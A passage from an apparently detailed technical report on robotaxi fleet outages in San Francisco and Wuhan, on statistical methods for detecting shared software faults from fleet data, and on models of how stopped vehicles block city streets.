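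The regulators may know the cause and have kept it to themselves. If so, they could judge whether Baidu has removed it, but other operators with a similar design could not learn from it. The draft of a new national standard, complete since June, requires cars to handle a lost connection on their own. Since 18 August, Baidu's terms of use have listed network faults, interrupted communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride.

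### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

About six months after the blackout, robotaxis got stuck in San Francisco again, this time without a power outage. Large crowds had come to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Mayor Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the cars had struggled with the growing crowds even before the fireworks began, and that by the end some were stopped in traffic lanes and had trapped the city's shuttle buses.

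ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of cars were stranded in and around the Presidio, the park next to the bridge. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, which it said had affected "several" of its vehicles. Human drivers were stuck for hours too, so congestion explains much of the problem, but the robotaxis seem to have made it worse by waiting behind stalled ones. At the corner of Lake and Arguello streets, a line of Waymo cars waited behind a disabled one, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). The human drivers further back slowly realised that these cars were not going to move, and overtook them one by one.

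Smith had noticed this chain of waiting cars during the blackout, and the president of the local firefighters' union told KQED that his members had seen it too: when the first car in a long line can't determine how to proceed, "the rest turn into paperweights". Each following car could probably have driven round a single broken-down vehicle, but a row of stationary cars looks very much like an ordinary traffic jam.

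Some of the cars appear to have run out of charge, although Waymo has not confirmed this in its published statements. ABC7 San Francisco, Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* and The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) all reported it, and the first two added that some cars had to be towed. Remote agents can't get a car to drive away once its battery is empty. The empty batteries can't have started the gridlock, because draining one takes hours of waiting. If a waiting car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, three hours use 9 kilowatt-hours, about a tenth of the battery in Waymo's Jaguars. Cars that ran out in the jam had therefore probably arrived with little charge, as a robotaxi may well do after an evening of trips.

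Many people in the area also lost their mobile connection, but ABC7 San Francisco does not report whether the cars lost theirs. Koopman told the station that a robotaxi without communication "can't get the help, and it's stuck". He added that even if the connection held, a few dozen agents could not free 100 cars at once.

Two other Waymo cars drove over lit fireworks in different parts of the city that night, and one, which was empty, caught fire. These incidents were reported alongside the gridlock but were unrelated to it, and they look more like a repeated failure.

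### Trigger, shared part and fallback

The Wuhan outage had a precedent in San Francisco. In 2022, WIRED reported, citing internal messages, that Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for about 20 minutes in May. It also reported that nearly 60 Cruise cars had stopped over a 90-minute period on the night of 28 June after losing contact with a company server. The fleet was very small by today's standards, and the incidents did not lead to anything like the Chinese licence freeze. Apollo Go had also had smaller disruptions. In July 2024, several of its cars stopped in Wuhan and caused a jam, and the following month a fault in its maps led it to suspend operations, according to FintecDaily.

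| Case | Trigger | What the cars shared | Fallback | What held up the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2022 | Lost contact with a company server | The server | Stop in place | The lost contact itself |
| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | Power cut and dark signals | The confirmation rule and one pool of remote agents | Wait at the junction for an answer | Too many requests, and a hotline overloaded by the same surge |
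| Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026 | Unspecified "system failure" | Probably the back end or the connection to it | Stop in the lane, even on elevated roads | Busy phone lines, SOS buttons that failed, staff who had to go from car to car |
| Waymo, San Francisco, July 2026 | Crowds and closed roads, perhaps an overloaded mobile network | The same few roads, remote agents and probably the network | Wait in traffic, in some cases until the battery was empty | Probably the same traffic |

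The last column matters most for the design of degraded operation. Each fallback relied on outside help, which the trigger also weakened. The blackout caused the cars to send questions, slowed the answers, and cut power to Waymo's own depots, where the cars were supposed to go. A crowd that traps a robotaxi also traps the tow truck. Multiplying the chance that a car stops by the chance that help is late would therefore greatly underestimate the risk of a long blockage, for the same reason as with the two cooling pumps in the beta-factor model.

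The cases also developed at different speeds. If the communication theory is right, a single event stopped the Wuhan cars, and an operator would have had no time to act before most of them were standing in the road. In December, the surge in requests came five hours after the first signals went dark, and Waymo suspended the service almost an hour after that, so an operator could have acted earlier. Waymo has since added an alert for such surges and a setting for notifying its cars of a regional blackout.

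### Four diagnoses

Right after the blackout, Koopman called the stoppages an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said they did not look like a software failure in the cars, and that the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems.

Missy Cummings, director of George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center and a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, also focused on remote staff. She told Reuters, in an article carried by Cyprus Mail, that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have a backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both want operators to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size.

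Waymo agrees with them that a backlog of requests was the mechanism, but places more emphasis on the blackout's extraordinary scale. It told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the state's current rulemaking needed to address. Its staff were more contrite at the hearing in March. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Cooper, when asked about the first responders' long waits, said "we did not perform well in that regard."

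Zhu believes that the loss of connection in Wuhan kept the operator from monitoring the cars and intervening. He also criticised how the cars then behaved, since ideally they would have pulled over to the roadside instead of stopping in active lanes.

These explanations are compatible, but they point to different fixes. Adding remote agents, as Cummings's argument implies, would have helped in San Francisco in December but done little in Wuhan if the cars' requests never reached the back end. Zhu's proposal would have helped on the ring road, where stopping on even a narrow shoulder is better than stopping in the fast lane. In a blacked-out city centre, hundreds of cars trying to pull over at once would soon have run out of kerb space, so Waymo would still have needed to get them off the streets early.

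Koopman's remedy, suspending service earlier, is easy to carry out and needs no new technology. It would have kept new trips from sending more cars into the area, but its effect on the number of stoppages is uncertain because cars without passengers still have to cross dark junctions on their way to the depot. Waymo has not released hourly counts of the stoppages, which would show whether they fell after 5:55 pm.

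The gridlock in July is a partial test of Koopman's broader claim that Waymo can't handle many stuck cars at once, whatever the reason. The company's corrections after December mainly dealt with blackouts, and they could not help when the lights were working and the roads were full. Koopman's claim predicted the July event better than a diagnosis tied to dark traffic signals did. More agents would not necessarily have solved the problem, since an agent can't clear a traffic jam.

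Koopman's distinction between the cars' software and the company's management is not entirely clear, because the rule that a car should wait at a junction for confirmation is itself software, and every Waymo car had it. Waymo's fix included a fleet-wide update that lets the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", so fewer of them request confirmation. The backlog came from combining the waiting rule with too few agents to handle the requests, so either hiring more agents or changing the rule would have reduced it.

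### Whether the driving software itself failed

Neither the stoppage during the December blackout nor the Wuhan outage is known to have started with an error in the driving model, the neural networks and planning software that interpret the street and choose a path. Waymo's cars generally recognised that the traffic signals were dark, and after nearly all their stops they drove on with nobody at the wheel. In Wuhan, at least one car pulled off the carriageway after receiving help.

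These events are therefore poor evidence on whether identical networks misread the same scene together, which is the question behind the laboratory experiments with detectors and language models. Using them to estimate how often perception errors affect a whole fleet at once would count the wrong kind of failure. They also do not show that adding a second, different driving model would make such stoppages rarer. If half of Waymo's cars had run another company's networks but had followed the same confirmation rule and shared the same agents, the backlog could have been just as long. The risk is that an operator would spend heavily on varied models and leave every car dependent on one server.

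The driving model may still have contributed, because software with higher confidence at dark signals would have sent fewer requests for confirmation. Waymo has not published what share of the 7,000 crossings involved a request, or whether that share rose after sunset. A sharp rise at dusk would suggest that perception was one of the causes, while a constant share would suggest that the cars just met more dark signals.

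The Wuhan case is more uncertain because there is no official cause. The order of entries in one stopped car's log would probably show whether the car lost its connection before or after its driving software reported a fault. Baidu presumably has about a hundred such logs.

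## How operators detect a shared failure from fleet data

One car's log may show why that car stopped, but an operator has to compare events from many cars to tell whether the rest of the fleet is about to stop too. The operator usually has to do this before anyone knows the cause. In a network outage, the operator has minutes to make the comparison, but when a latent fault appears every few days, it can take weeks to notice that the events are related.

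### From one car to a decision

A robotaxi's sensors produce far more data than a mobile network can carry. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) puts the output of one research project's sensors at about 33 gigabytes per kilometre. At that rate, 800 cars each driving 150 miles a day would produce more than 6 million gigabytes daily. The onboard software therefore has to select the moments worth keeping, using triggers such as a collision, hard braking, a request for remote assistance or an unusually long stop.

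Aslam and colleagues add two triggers for perception errors. A function monitor compares several perception models in the same car and flags any that deviates too far from the others. An anomaly monitor flags objects unlike those in the training data. After either flag, the car records the sensor data and the conflicting outputs, and if it can't resolve the problem, a person in a control centre gets an alert. Zoox has a "robot monitor" that assesses the overall health of a vehicle's hardware and software, according to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026).

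A car can immediately send a short message with the event's time, place and type, the software version and the map edition. It can upload the much larger recording once it is back at the depot. The operator's servers count the events, divide them by the miles driven and compare the resulting rate with a baseline, such as the rate on the same roads under the previous software. If the rate is too high, engineers look at the recordings.

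*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, gives an example of such a review. (At Level 3, the system drives by itself in limited conditions, but a driver must be ready to take over.) A dedicated team works around the clock to examine every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet, meaning every manoeuvre that brings a car to its minimal risk condition. If these cluster unexpectedly in a region or on a stretch of road, BMW must immediately shut the system down there, under criteria fixed in advance, even if the team doesn't yet know the cause.

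### What the events have in common

Suppose that a fleet operates in two cities, that half the cars in each run a new software version, and that all four groups drive the same number of miles. Twenty cars brake for no visible reason. If 17 of them run the new version and are spread over both cities, operators have good reason to suspect that version, because cars with the old version drove the same streets in the same weather and only three braked this way. If the version made no difference, 17 or more of the 20 events would involve the new one only about once in 800 such cases.

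If instead 17 of the events happened in one city, and both versions were equally affected, the new version can't explain them. The cause is probably something in that city, such as a power cut, a flood or a closed road. Both versions may still share a weakness that only conditions in that city expose.

| Events cluster by | Likely explanation | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, in several cities | A defect that came with the version | Do cars with the old version pass the same spots without trouble? |
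| Place, across versions | An outage, closure, crowd or flood | Are human drivers having trouble there too? |
| Map edition | An error in the map | Does the map match the street? |
| Weather, in several cities | A weakness in perception or an ODD that is too wide | Did earlier storms have the same effect? |
| Minute, across places | A server, the network or a clock | Did the cars lose contact before they stopped? |

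The comparison between the old and new versions fails if the operator gives the new version to one city first. A sandstorm in Phoenix would then look like a defect in the version that only Phoenix has. Choosing cars at random within every city avoids this. Once the whole fleet has the release, the operator can compare it only with earlier data, from when the weather and traffic were different. An operator can keep a few cars on the old version for longer, but those cars miss the update's improvements.

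Many defects cluster by both software version and place, because they appear only where something triggers them. The 13 incidents in the Waymo recall came from both Phoenix and the Bay Area, as Curry (2026) also reported in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, and the cars in both places ran the same software. One badly marked closure could have misled the seven cars that drove into Bay Area roadworks on 18 May, but it would not explain the incidents in Phoenix.

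### Testing after every event

Once an update is out, an operator can check after every event whether the evidence is already sufficient, which is quicker than waiting a fixed number of days and then counting the events. Abraham Wald developed a method for these repeated checks, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), during the Second World War.

The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the event rate is unchanged and that it has tripled. If events are independent, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. Let n be the number of events so far and m the number expected at the old rate. The data are then 3ⁿ × e⁻²ᵐ times as probable under the tripled rate as under the old one. The logarithm of this ratio is easier to work with:

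Score = n × ln 3 − 2m

Every event adds about 1.1 to the score, and every mile without an event lowers it a little. The test stops when the score crosses one of two limits, which depend on the error rates the operator will accept. For a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real tripling of the event rate, the upper limit is ln(0.9/0.001), or 6.8, and the lower is ln(0.1/0.999), or −2.3. The operator treats the update as faulty if the score rises above 6.8 and clears it if the score falls below −2.3.

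A fleet of 800 cars that each drive 150 miles a day covers 120,000 miles a day. At one event per 100,000 miles, it has 1.2 events a day. If an update triples this to 3.6, the score rises by about 1.56 a day on average, because each event adds 1.1 and each day subtracts 2.4. The test then has a 90% chance of ending at a score of 6.8 and a 10% chance of ending at −2.3, for an average of 5.9. It therefore takes a little under 4 days and about 14 events on average. A test of fixed length with the same error rates would need about a week.

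| Cars with the update | Miles a day | Average time to a verdict, rate tripled | Events by then | Average time to a verdict, rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (whole fleet) | 120,000 | 3.8 days | 14 | 2.1 days |
| 40 (5% of the fleet) | 6,000 | 76 days | 14 | 42 days |

Large increases are much easier to detect. If the update makes the event a hundred times as frequent, the full fleet has five events an hour. In a test designed for that increase, each event adds 4.6 to the score, so two events within about half an hour are enough for an alarm, and the average time to an alarm is about 25 minutes. The test for a tripled rate would also detect the change, but it needs seven events, which takes nearly an hour and a half. Running several tests side by side therefore makes sense.

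These times are approximate. Wald's formula leaves out how far the last event takes the score past the limit, although the 25-minute figure allows for this. The calculation also assumes that the operator knows the old rate exactly, that reports arrive immediately and that the rate is constant through the day. The test's stated error rates hold only for the increase it was designed to detect. If the rate has doubled, a test designed to detect a tripling clears the update more than half the time.

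The test's most doubtful assumption is that events are independent. Seven cars that enter the same roadworks within an hour or two are enough to push the score over the limit. Something is clearly wrong in that case, but the events are not evidence that the rate has tripled everywhere. An operator can count such a group as one incident in this test and raise a separate alarm about the location.

### When nobody knows the starting date

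The SPRT works well for detecting failures caused by a software update, because the operator knows when the update went out and can start the test then. The operator has no such start date for failures caused by a camera lens that clouds with age or a new type of roadwork sign. If the test has already run through a year of normal driving when one of these failures begins, the score is far below zero, and it would take months of higher failure rates to bring it back up.

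The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, solves this with a small change. It uses the same score but never lets it fall below zero, so good months in the past can't hide a bad week. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control in factories. For the 800 cars, each day changes the score by 1.1 times the number of events, minus 2.4:

| Day | Events | Change | CUSUM score |
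|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3 | +0.9 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 5 | +3.1 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 4 | +2.0 | 8.0 |

With an alarm limit of 6.8, the operator learns of the problem on day 7. The engineers can also estimate the date of the change from the start of the rise and compare it with the dates of map releases and server changes.

CUSUM has no lower limit at which it clears a fleet, so it will eventually produce a false alarm. Its reliability is therefore better expressed as the average time between false alarms, which is roughly three years with these numbers. A true tripling takes about four days to detect.

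Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, used the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, on a small testbed for automated valet parking. They monitored the processor load and memory use of seven backend software services, not the driving. Page-Hinkley detects a lasting shift in the average, a second test detects changes in the shape of each measurement's distribution, and a third detects unusual combinations of measurements. The system reports that conditions have changed only if all three tests are positive, which avoids false alarms but delays detection somewhat.

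In their results, the system's score for finding anomalies, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.69 to 0.52 after a real software update, because the update had changed what normal operation looked like. Retraining with an operator's help raised it to 0.65. A monitor can therefore be least accurate just after an update, when the operator needs it most. During retraining, the system also treats an anomaly as a false alarm unless an expert has confirmed it. This guards against alert fatigue, but if the staff are too busy to confirm real faults, the system learns to ignore them.

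### What a staged release does and does not buy

A staged release comes late in a longer sequence of checks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tests on stored scenarios, simulator stress tests, replay in a digital copy of the system and then shadow mode. In shadow mode, the new software runs alongside the old and logs what it would have done without controlling anything. A limited release comes next, and the full release should follow only after the operator has tested its monitoring and its ability to roll back to the previous version.

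Shadow mode can find problems that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with embodied AI agents, shadow mode revealed 17 additional cases of drift from policy per run and 8 cases of unstable retrying. It has a particular weakness in cars because the new software's choices are never carried out. If the new software would have driven past a school bus while the old software waited, the log records the disagreement but not what would have happened next.

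In the table above, a tripled rate produces about 14 events before the alarm whether 800 cars have the update or 40. The evidence depends on miles and events, which the smaller group takes twenty times as long to accumulate. If the operator waits for the alarm, a staged release doesn't reduce the number of people who experience the fault before detection.

The events prevented by updating only 40 cars are the ones that would follow the alarm. If engineers need five days to confirm the fault and withdraw the update, the full fleet has another 18 events, while the 40 cars have about one. The difference can be large, since in the school-bus case Waymo took more than five weeks from the first known event just to decide on a hotfix.

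A staged release is even more useful against sudden failures. If an update makes every car that has it stop at midnight, 40 cars stop in the street instead of 800, and operators can see the failure without a statistical test. A hundredfold increase in an otherwise rare event takes about 8 hours to detect with 40 cars, compared with 25 minutes with 800, but about two events occur before detection in both cases.

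Few operators will wait 76 days for each release. If the stage lasts a week and the event rate has tripled, the 40 cars would have 1.26 events on average, with a 28% chance of none. A week without events therefore lowers the odds of a tripled rate by just over half, which is weak grounds for sending the update to the other 760 cars. Widening the release to 25% of the fleet would cut the average time to a decision to 15 days.

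The operator can also monitor a more frequent event, such as hard braking. If hard braking happens once per 1,000 miles, the operator can detect a tripling in about 18 hours with data from 40 cars. But a fault can triple the number of crashes without affecting hard braking, particularly if the car never detects what it is about to hit.

A small group of cars also won't meet every driving condition. A dry week provides no evidence about sleet, whether the group has 40 cars or 800. Delay is also risky if the update corrects a dangerous fault, because cars outside the first stage keep the old behaviour until they are updated. Operators may therefore be justified in releasing an urgent correction faster than a new feature, with closer monitoring to compensate.

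### How two events change the estimate for every car

Tests such as the SPRT end in an alarm or a clearance. Bayesian updating instead gives a running probability, which is useful when there are very few events and the operator already has some idea of how likely a fault is.

Suppose that 2% of updates contain a certain shared fault. The fleet averages 0.1 events a day of the type this fault causes when the fault is absent, and 1 a day when it is present. Two such events occur on the day after a release. The Poisson probability of exactly two events is 0.184 with the fault and 0.0045 without it, so two events are about 41 times as probable with the fault. Multiplying the pre-release odds of 2 to 98 by 41 gives odds of about 83 to 100, or a 45% probability that the update contains the fault.

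| Events on the first day | Chance of a shared fault | Expected events a day from now on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.90 |

Before the release, the operator expected 0.12 events a day. After two events, it expects more than four times that rate. The higher estimate applies equally to the cars that have had no event, because they run the same software.

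The result depends heavily on the prior chance of a fault. If that is 0.2% instead of 2%, two events raise it to only 7.5%, and if it is 10%, they raise it to 82%. An operator can estimate the prior from the share of its past releases that turned out to have such faults. The result also depends on whether the two events are separate. If both cars met the same fallen tree, the events are closer to a single event, and the chance of a fault is about 8%. Even so, a 45% chance is far more than enough to justify waking an engineer. Whether it justifies stopping cars depends on how harmful the fault is and on the consequences of stopping them.

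Fleet data can raise the estimated risk even when nothing has failed. In *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) proposed pooling data from all of a manufacturer's vehicles to learn how often they meet each kind of situation. After t tests without a failure in a situation, they estimate the probability of failure there as 1/(2 + t). For example, if software has passed 98 tests in roadworks and 9,998 in ordinary traffic, the estimates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. If the fleet then moves from a city where roadworks make up 1% of situations to one where they make up 10%, the average estimate rises more than fivefold. The operator would then run more roadworks tests before an accident happens.

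### Alarms in service

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases safety-relevant software or enters new areas, partly to ensure that monitoring is in place to catch new risks. The December blackout showed a gap in that monitoring. In its January filing, Waymo described an internal alert for sudden increases in requests for help with dark traffic signals. The alert is meant to help the company respond sooner. Incident managers are on duty around the clock to coordinate the response and can call on more than 100 specialists.

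Requests for help are frequent enough for such an alert to work quickly. Waymo has not published its request rates, but if the cars normally sent 20 requests an hour and the number jumped to 200, a sequential test with the same error limits as before would sound an alarm within about two minutes. In the December blackout, Waymo suspended the service nearly an hour after the surge began. An alert could have saved some of that time, though it would not have shortened the time people took to decide.

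An alert on dark signals could have sounded five hours earlier, but the cars had coped with smaller outages, so it would often have called in staff unnecessarily. An operator could use the number of dark signals as an early warning to bring in more staff and keep the surge in requests as the trigger for stronger measures. Neither alert would detect a crowd that traps cars where the lights are working. A test on every kind of request for help would cover more cases.

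Tesla's withdrawal of FSD Beta 10.3 in October 2021 is an older example of a fast rollback. This was driver assistance software with a human at the wheel, unlike a robotaxi's ADS. Tesla sent the update to the limited group of customers in its early access programme late on Saturday 23 October. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) explains that the update broke communication between two chips when a car woke from certain standby modes. The neural networks on one chip then ran irregularly and miscalculated the speed of other vehicles, which could cause false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking.

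Customers began to report this on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it switched off automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, restored an older version, or did both. By the evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a fix, which they tested overnight and began releasing on Monday morning. When Tesla first filed the recall on 29 October, only 17 cars still lacked the fix. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

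The speed is impressive, but the first signal came from people. Tesla's chronology mentions customer reports but no telemetry alarm. Tesla received 39 reports from 11,728 cars, or about one per 300. An empty robotaxi has no passenger to report unnecessary braking, so its operator depends more on automatic triggers. The Tesla fault was also easier to diagnose because it had a clear cause and engineers could reproduce it at will. A fault that requires a certain sun angle and a wet road would take longer to reproduce.

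Switching off emergency braking removed a safety function that vehicles might have needed that Sunday. A rollback also has risks, because it brings back the old version's faults, and that version may no longer work with the current maps or servers. Nor does a rollback fix a power cut. The operator's degradation policy should determine how it responds to an alarm.

### Faults that produce no signal

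The calculations above include only events that the operator knows about. When a car's software makes an error with high confidence, the car doesn't brake, request help or report a problem. Remote staff may miss the error too, because, as Waymo writes, they respond to requests from the cars and don't monitor them continuously. The Waymo cars that drove on past school buses were following a prediction that they should clear the way.

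If the onboard triggers catch only one in ten of the events caused by a fault, the operator needs 38 days instead of 4 to detect the tripled rate with data from the full fleet. The operator still sees 14 events before detecting it, but about 140 have occurred by then.

One remedy is to examine ordinary driving as well as the events that the cars report. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Critic, a set of AI models that searches the fleet's driving logs for poor behaviour and can flag events that the car treated as normal. Engineers use what it finds to train the driving software, and the Critic then checks in simulation whether the problem is gone.

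Waymo built the Critic and the driving software on the same foundation model. The experiments with detectors and language models suggest that related models share many errors, so the Critic may overlook some of the same things as the car. However, the Critic reviews logs, which also show what happened next. A shape that the car took for a shadow may be recognizable as a cyclist two seconds later. Waymo has not published how many of the car's unnoticed errors the Critic finds. Police citations, complaints from schools and a random sample of trips reviewed by people are slower, but they don't depend on the same model.

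If cars lose their connection and stop reporting during an outage, a simple count of events drops and the fleet appears to be doing well. The operator should only count miles for which it has received data. It can also have every car send a short signal at regular intervals and treat silence as an event. When 100 cars in different districts fall silent in the same minute, that is strong evidence of a shared failure, though it doesn't show whether the cars are still driving. Recordings that stay on board until the cars return to the depot arrive too late to help with the outage, but they can still establish the cause.

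Updates can also change how readily a car reports trouble. For example, Waymo's software change after the blackout should reduce the number of requests at dark junctions whether or not the cars make fewer mistakes there. Comparing the new request rate with the old one would be misleading, so the operator needs a measure that doesn't depend on the car's confidence, such as how often other drivers had to brake for it.

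Searching for clusters creates false alarms. An operator might track 20 types of event in 10 cities for 5 software versions, which makes 1,000 separate series. If each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, there will be one false alarm on average, and a 63% chance of at least one if the series are independent. Dividing the permitted error by 1,000 for each series solves this, but it raises the alarm threshold from 6.8 to 13.7 and the average number of events needed to detect a tripled rate from 14 to about 28. Each series also covers only part of the fleet, which makes the wait longer. An operator can reduce the number of comparisons by deciding before a release which types of event matter most, and use the remaining series only to suggest where engineers should look.

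### What outsiders can see

A city or a researcher can do very little of this analysis. Waymo publishes its crashes and driverless miles online, but with a delay. The edition of 16 September 2025 contained data up to the end of June, so every crash in it was at least 11 weeks old (Waymo, 2025). The files give miles by location, so an outsider can compare cities, but comparing software versions would also require the miles driven with each version.

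Crashes are also too rare to give early warning of a problem, and the companies mostly keep data on more frequent events private, as Waymo does with its quarterly stoppage figures. Waymo keeps detailed records of its cars' requests for help, but it declined to tell Senator Markey how many they send per mile and called the number "not material", according to a press report reposted in techyes' *Waymo remote assistance senate letter robotaxi philippines*.

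Companies have some reasons not to publish these figures. A high request rate can be a sign of caution, but a newspaper might well present it as incompetence. A regulator could still receive the figures in confidence. With weekly counts of stops and requests, the miles driven and the software version, the regulator could run the same tests as the operator without waiting for a school district to collect videos.

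## Models of what happens when many cars stop or ask for help together

By the time an operator confirms a shared failure, some of its cars may already be stopped in traffic while others wait for a remote agent. The harm then depends on how many streets the stopped cars block and how quickly the agents respond. Researchers have modelled both, mostly in separate papers.

### How scattered cars close a road

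Percolation theory studies how randomly scattered things connect to span a whole system. For example, water flows easily past stones thrown at random into a stream until a few happen to land side by side and form a dam.

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, applied this idea to cars that a hacker disables all at once. They simulated a three-lane road and disabled a random share of the cars. Traffic then either continued at a much lower rate or stopped completely, and almost no runs fell in between. It stopped completely in about 85% of the runs, but this figure mainly reflects the range they tested, which went up to disabling every car. The outcome depended on the density of disabled cars and hardly at all on the number of cars still moving.

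A two-lane road closes when two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes stand so close together that a third can't weave between them. Vivek and colleagues set this distance, s, at 14 metres, twice the length that a car takes up in dense traffic. For a road of length L with k lanes and n disabled cars in each lane, the probability of closure is

P = 1 − [1 − qᵏ⁻¹]^(nᵏ), with q = (s/L)(2 − s/L)

Here q is the chance that two cars placed at random in neighbouring lanes are within 14 metres of each other. If each of k lanes has n disabled cars, there are nᵏ possible groups with one car from each lane. A group closes the road if all k − 1 of its neighbouring pairs are that close. On a 1 km road, q is about 0.028. Six disabled cars in each of two lanes form 36 pairs, so the road stays open with a probability of 0.972³⁶, or about 36%.

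| Lanes on a 1 km road | Closed with 6 disabled cars per lane | Closed with 13 per lane |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 99% |
| 3 | 15% | 82% |
| 4 | 3% | 46% |

The formula treats the groups as independent even though they share cars. It still closely matched both the simulations and recorded positions of real cars on American roads.

### The point at which Manhattan breaks up

Vivek and colleagues then closed each street on a map of Manhattan at random, with the probability given by the formula. With few disabled cars, one large connected network remains and only small pieces break off. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the second-largest piece reaches its maximum size, which is comparable to that of the largest piece. Above that density, no network of open roads connects most of the city, and far fewer junctions still have a route to a hospital or fire station. Above about 20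 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, almost every street is closed.

Thirteen cars per kilometre is about 10% of what Manhattan's streets can hold, or 30% of the cars on them in medium traffic. Each of the four largest makes accounts for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. If a hacker disabled the cars of one of these makes at rush hour, there would be an over 40% chance that the city's streets would break up into disconnected areas. If the cars' communications were split into 20 separate networks, an attack on any one network would have a less than 10% chance of causing this.

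The formula gives every single-lane road a closure probability of 1 as soon as the density of disabled cars is above zero, even if the road itself contains none. The model therefore closes every single-lane street in Manhattan at once, which exaggerates the damage at low densities.

The model also ignores junctions. Vivek and colleagues estimate that this overlooks only about one blocked junction in the whole city, but they base the estimate on a 1 km road with 15 disabled cars per lane. Such a road is almost certainly closed already, so adding a 20-metre junction can't change the probability much. For a 100-metre block at the same density, the formula gives a closure probability of 49% without the junction and 55% with it. Over Manhattan's roughly 10,000 junctions, that difference comes to about 600 blocked junctions.

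### Queues behind the stopped cars

In the Manhattan model, a street closes only if disabled cars block every lane. In reality, traffic also backs up behind a partial obstruction, which Vivek and colleagues call clogging. In their simulations of a Manhattan-like grid, clogging slowed traffic at densities well below the threshold.

Vivek (2020), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, modelled how such queues spread. His grid has 80 single-lane roads, each 200 metres long with room for 25 cars. Blocking one road immediately cuts off about 6% of the routes, and blocking 40 cuts off about 90%. Cars that can't get through then line up, and every 25 of them fill another road. Eventually the whole grid jams, even if only one road was blocked at the start. The equations leave out drivers who turn round and crews who clear the road, so the jam can only grow.

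Vivek studied Boston using mobile phone records of morning rush-hour trips. About 10% of the fastest routes passed through a single junction, and almost 80% passed through at least one of the most important 5% of junctions. If such junctions were attacked, stopped vehicles would fill half of the city's road space within two to four hours. Blocking more than 5% of the junctions would hardly speed this up.

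### Random stops and real ones

Both papers model hacked cars that stay where they stop, while most stopped robotaxis move again after some minutes. Robotaxi fleets are also far smaller than the number of cars needed to break up Manhattan's street network. Assuming that the area of San Francisco's December blackout had 1,000 km of traffic lanes, if all 829 Waymo cars that entered it had stopped at random places at once, there would have been 0.8 per kilometre of lane, about a sixteenth of the Manhattan threshold. They would have closed about 0.4% of 200-metre two-lane blocks, and about 15% of single-lane blocks of that length would have contained a stopped car.

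Real stops aren't randomly placed, which can make them less harmful. Ten disabled cars scattered evenly over both lanes of a 1 km road have about a 50% chance of closing it. If the same ten cars queue in one lane, the other lane stays open, as it would after a single breakdown.

A line of ten cars is about 70 metres long and can extend back through the previous junction, blocking the cross street as well. Robotaxis waiting at traffic lights that are out are also stopped where routes meet. The Boston results suggest that a few stops at certain junctions can affect more trips than many stops in side streets.

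For a given number of stopped cars, clustering therefore probably leaves more of the city open but makes conditions worse in the affected district. With a fleet of several hundred cars, most of the danger comes from clustering, because the same cars scattered at random would close few multi-lane streets. With the tens of thousands of cars in the hacking scenario, random placement might well be worse than clustering. None of the simulations described here tests this with robotaxis that stop at junctions, queue behind each other and later drive on.

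### How long a car waits for an answer

How long robotaxis stand in the road also depends on the remote staff who answer their requests for help. In a finite-source queue, a fixed number of customers request service, and a customer who is waiting can't ask again. This fits remote assistance fairly well, since a car waiting at one junction can't run into trouble at the next.

Let N be the number of cars, c the number of agents and S the average time an agent spends on a request. After an answer, a car drives for an average time Z before it asks again. If R is the average response time, from the request to the end of the agent's work on it, each car makes one request every Z + R minutes, and the fleet makes N/(Z + R) requests a minute. The agents can't complete more than c/S a minute. In the long run, the first rate can't exceed the second, so

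N/(Z + R) ≤ c/S, and therefore R ≥ NS/c − Z

R also can't be shorter than S. The mean response time is therefore at least the larger of S and NS/c − Z.

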